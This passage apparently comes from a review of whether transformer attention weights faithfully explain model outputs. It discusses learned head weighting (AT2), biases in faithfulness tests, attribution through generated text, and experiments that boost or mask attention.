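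Attention weights may explain a transformer's output better or worse than they explain a recurrent classifier's. A single head accounts for only a small part of what the model does. But all information that moves between positions passes through some head, so the full set of weights limits what the model could have used more tightly than any one heatmap does.

The usual way to combine the heads is to average them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives a word or sentence $s$ the score

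$$w_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head.

The coefficients can change which word scores higher. In an invented example, one head gives 0.6 of its weight to "frost" and 0.1 to "Tuesday", while a second gives them 0 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads gives 0.30 for "frost" and 0.45 for "Tuesday". If removing words shows that the answer depends on the words the first head attends to, the method might learn coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.05 for the second. The scores would then be 0.60 for "frost" and 0.14 for "Tuesday".

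To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random halves of the context from the model and recorded how the probability of its original answer changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2's scores with the actual effects of removing parts of the text, for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. AT2 did consistently better than averaged attention and gradients. It was about as good as a method that has to remove parts of each new text many times, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. Using AT2's scores to discard less important passages before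 asking a question also improved the answers more than using averaged attention did.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. The head with the highest coefficient attended to words that were clearly relevant to the answer. The head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text, and it comes closest to a scattered head in this study. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

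A coefficient near zero means that a head's weights didn't improve the prediction of which words mattered. The head could still be useful if its weights add nothing to what other heads' weights already indicate, or if its effect isn't proportional to its weights. The evaluation also suits the method, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of removal. They therefore claim only that attention can faithfully represent the effects of removing parts of the text.

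### Flaws in the faithfulness tests

Removing words can produce texts unlike any that the model saw in training, so the output may change because the text is unfamiliar rather than because an important word is missing. Some tests therefore blank out words at random, with probabilities based on their scores. Sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when high-scoring words tend to be kept, so that a word with a score of 0.9 is kept 90% of the time. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output moves when high-scoring words tend to be blanked out.

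In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this procedure favours methods that give high scores to everything. On film reviews, last-layer attention in a Llama model kept 17 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.052. Random scores kept 80 words and reached 0.132, so they looked more than twice as faithful only because more of the text remained.

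To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the expected share from 50% to 36% without changing the order. They then average the results over many shares. The table gives the averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The last column shows the best of the nine methods.

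| Measure | Last-layer attention | Random scores | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, one model | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.505 |
| Sufficiency, the other | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.467 |
| Comprehensiveness, one model | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.919 |
| Comprehensiveness, the other | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.520 |

Attention did nearly as well as the best method on sufficiency but no better than chance on comprehensiveness. The lower comprehensiveness score in the first model comes from a single dataset of yes/no questions. Without that dataset, attention would beat random scores by 0.57 to 0.50. Huang and Chan also observe that methods tended to beat random scores only when the test kept (for sufficiency) or removed (for comprehensiveness) more than half of the high-scoring content. So none of the methods was good at picking out a few decisive words. Using the last layer may also put attention at a disadvantage,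 because that layer's vectors have already been mixed by every earlier layer.

Another remedy is to train the model on text with missing tokens. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to reconstruct text in which many tokens had been masked. A mask is therefore a familiar sign of missing information, so removing a word in a test no longer creates an unfamiliar input. This doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

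### Influence through generated text

A language model's output also depends on the text it has already generated, and methods that score only the prompt miss this influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) scores every earlier sentence, including those the model generated, and traces the influence of generated sentences back to the prompt.

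Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem in two steps. 90% of the influence on the final answer comes from the first step and 10% from the third sentence of the prompt. The first step depends equally on the first two sentences. A method that measures only direct influence from the prompt would attribute the answer entirely to the third sentence. Tracing the first step's influence back to the prompt gives 45% to each of the first two sentences and 10% to the third.

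On mathematics problems, this correction improved all five underlying methods in all four models, on both of the faithfulness tests that Walker and Ewetz used. One of the five methods multiplies attention, summed over all heads and layers, by integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Without the correction, on one of the tests, multiplying by attention improved on integrated gradients alone in two of eight combinations of model and dataset, did worse in five and made no difference in one. Summed attention thus seems to add little to a good gradient method, unlike the learned combination of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

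Methods that replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens usually did best, but the test does the same, which gave these methods an advantage. Walker and Ewetz also discard negative influences and assume that influence passes linearly from step to step, which simplifies what a transformer does.

### Raising and masking attention directly

If attention to certain tokens causes a model to predict well, more attention to them should help. Dangal and Shakya tested this in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. In every head, they added a constant $\delta$ to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they suspected help the model carry context forward. A constant of 2 multiplies the exponentials of these scores by 7.4, which would raise these tokens' share of a head's attention from 10% to 45%, for example.

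The measured increase was much smaller, between 16% and 24% of the original average weight. This is probably because many heads give a sink so much weight that a bonus of 2 has little effect. Dangal and Shakya found no reliable benefit in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and some harm in the larger one. In OPT-1.3B, a gain at short distances and a loss at longer ones roughly cancelled out.

They ran the experiment with only two random seeds for each Llama model, and they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, although most of the missing benefits concern longer distances. They also applied the same constant to all heads, which could have helped some and disrupted others. The result is good evidence against the idea that more attention to function words is generally useful. It is weaker evidence about attention in general, because these words may have contained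 no more useful information. Xue and colleagues found that fixing all the weights destroyed a model's ability to complete passages, so at least some of a model's attention has to go to the right tokens.

In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, adding a new comma at a clause boundary lowered the probability of the target word by only 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of the information that builds up in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. But they inserted the content words at random places, so part of the difference may come from position.

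They also argue that how fast attention fades with distance doesn't predict whether a model can retrieve a fact. Their main comparison doesn't support this, because the model whose attention faded faster was also worse at retrieval. At 80 tokens, that model, the smaller Llama, ranked the right name above three distractors in 58.5% of trials, against 84.0% for OPT-1.3B. The better evidence for their view is that both models improved as the fact moved further away and received less attention, although greater distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

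Masking attention gave a clearer result in a different kind of model. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) built a system that forecasts medical measurements, such as sodium or heart rate, by attending to the latest values of other variables. For each forecast on intensive-care data, they removed the three variables with the most attention weight and rescaled the remaining weights. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, to about 19 times its normal value. Removing the three variables with the least weight changed it by about 0.00001.

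The contrast is less informative than it looks. Deleting weights close to zero can hardly change an average, whether or not attention identifies what matters, while deleting the largest can leave little of the total weight. In one published example, the top three variables held 91% of the weight, so rescaling would multiply the remaining weights by 11 and produce an average the model had probably never encountered. Joshi and Hauskrecht tested only these two conditions. Removing three random variables, or the three with the largest gradients, would have shown whether attention ranks the variables well.

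There is still good reason to expect this model's attention weights to be faithful. Before the attention step, it computes each vector from a single variable, much like the averaging encoders in which Jain and Wallace found the best agreement. In a deep transformer, only the first layer has this property.

### Using the weights, including scattered ones

Attention weights are reliable evidence of which positions a head reads from, but not of which words it reads or how much each position contributes. None of the experiments above undermines this limited use.

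A single head's attention weights can suggest which inputs mattered, but those guesses need testing. Averaging the weights over all heads works only in some models. A learned combination of the heads' weights can predict well how removing an input changes the output, but learning it requires measuring those effects on many examples. When a decision depends on the answer, such as whether a hiring model uses gender, changing the relevant words and observing the output is safer than relying on a low weight as evidence that the model ignores them.

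Attention weights alone can't show why a model gave a particular answer. Two models could have identical heatmaps, with both attending from "=" to the numbers in "36+62=", while one adds the numbers and the other recalls a memorised sum. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the heads and feed-forward networks do with the information, from interventions like those on Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts.

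Scattered weights make it easier to mistake a chance pattern for an explanation. In a text of 100 tokens, a head that attends to arbitrary words has a 1% chance of giving its largest weight to any particular one. Among 1,024 such heads, about ten would do so by chance, so someone who searches the heatmaps for a head that attends to "frost" will almost certainly find one. A heatmap chosen this way is evidence only if the same head also attends to the relevant words in new texts.

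A scattered heatmap doesn't show that the model's answer was arbitrary, or that the head played no part in it. Other heads may have carried the decisive information, and the scattered head may follow a rule that nobody has found. If a head spreads its weight over 100 words to detect that a text is in German, removing any one of them will hardly change the output, but removing many at once would reveal the effect. A list of the most important words would still be a poor explanation, because the answer depends on what the words have in common.
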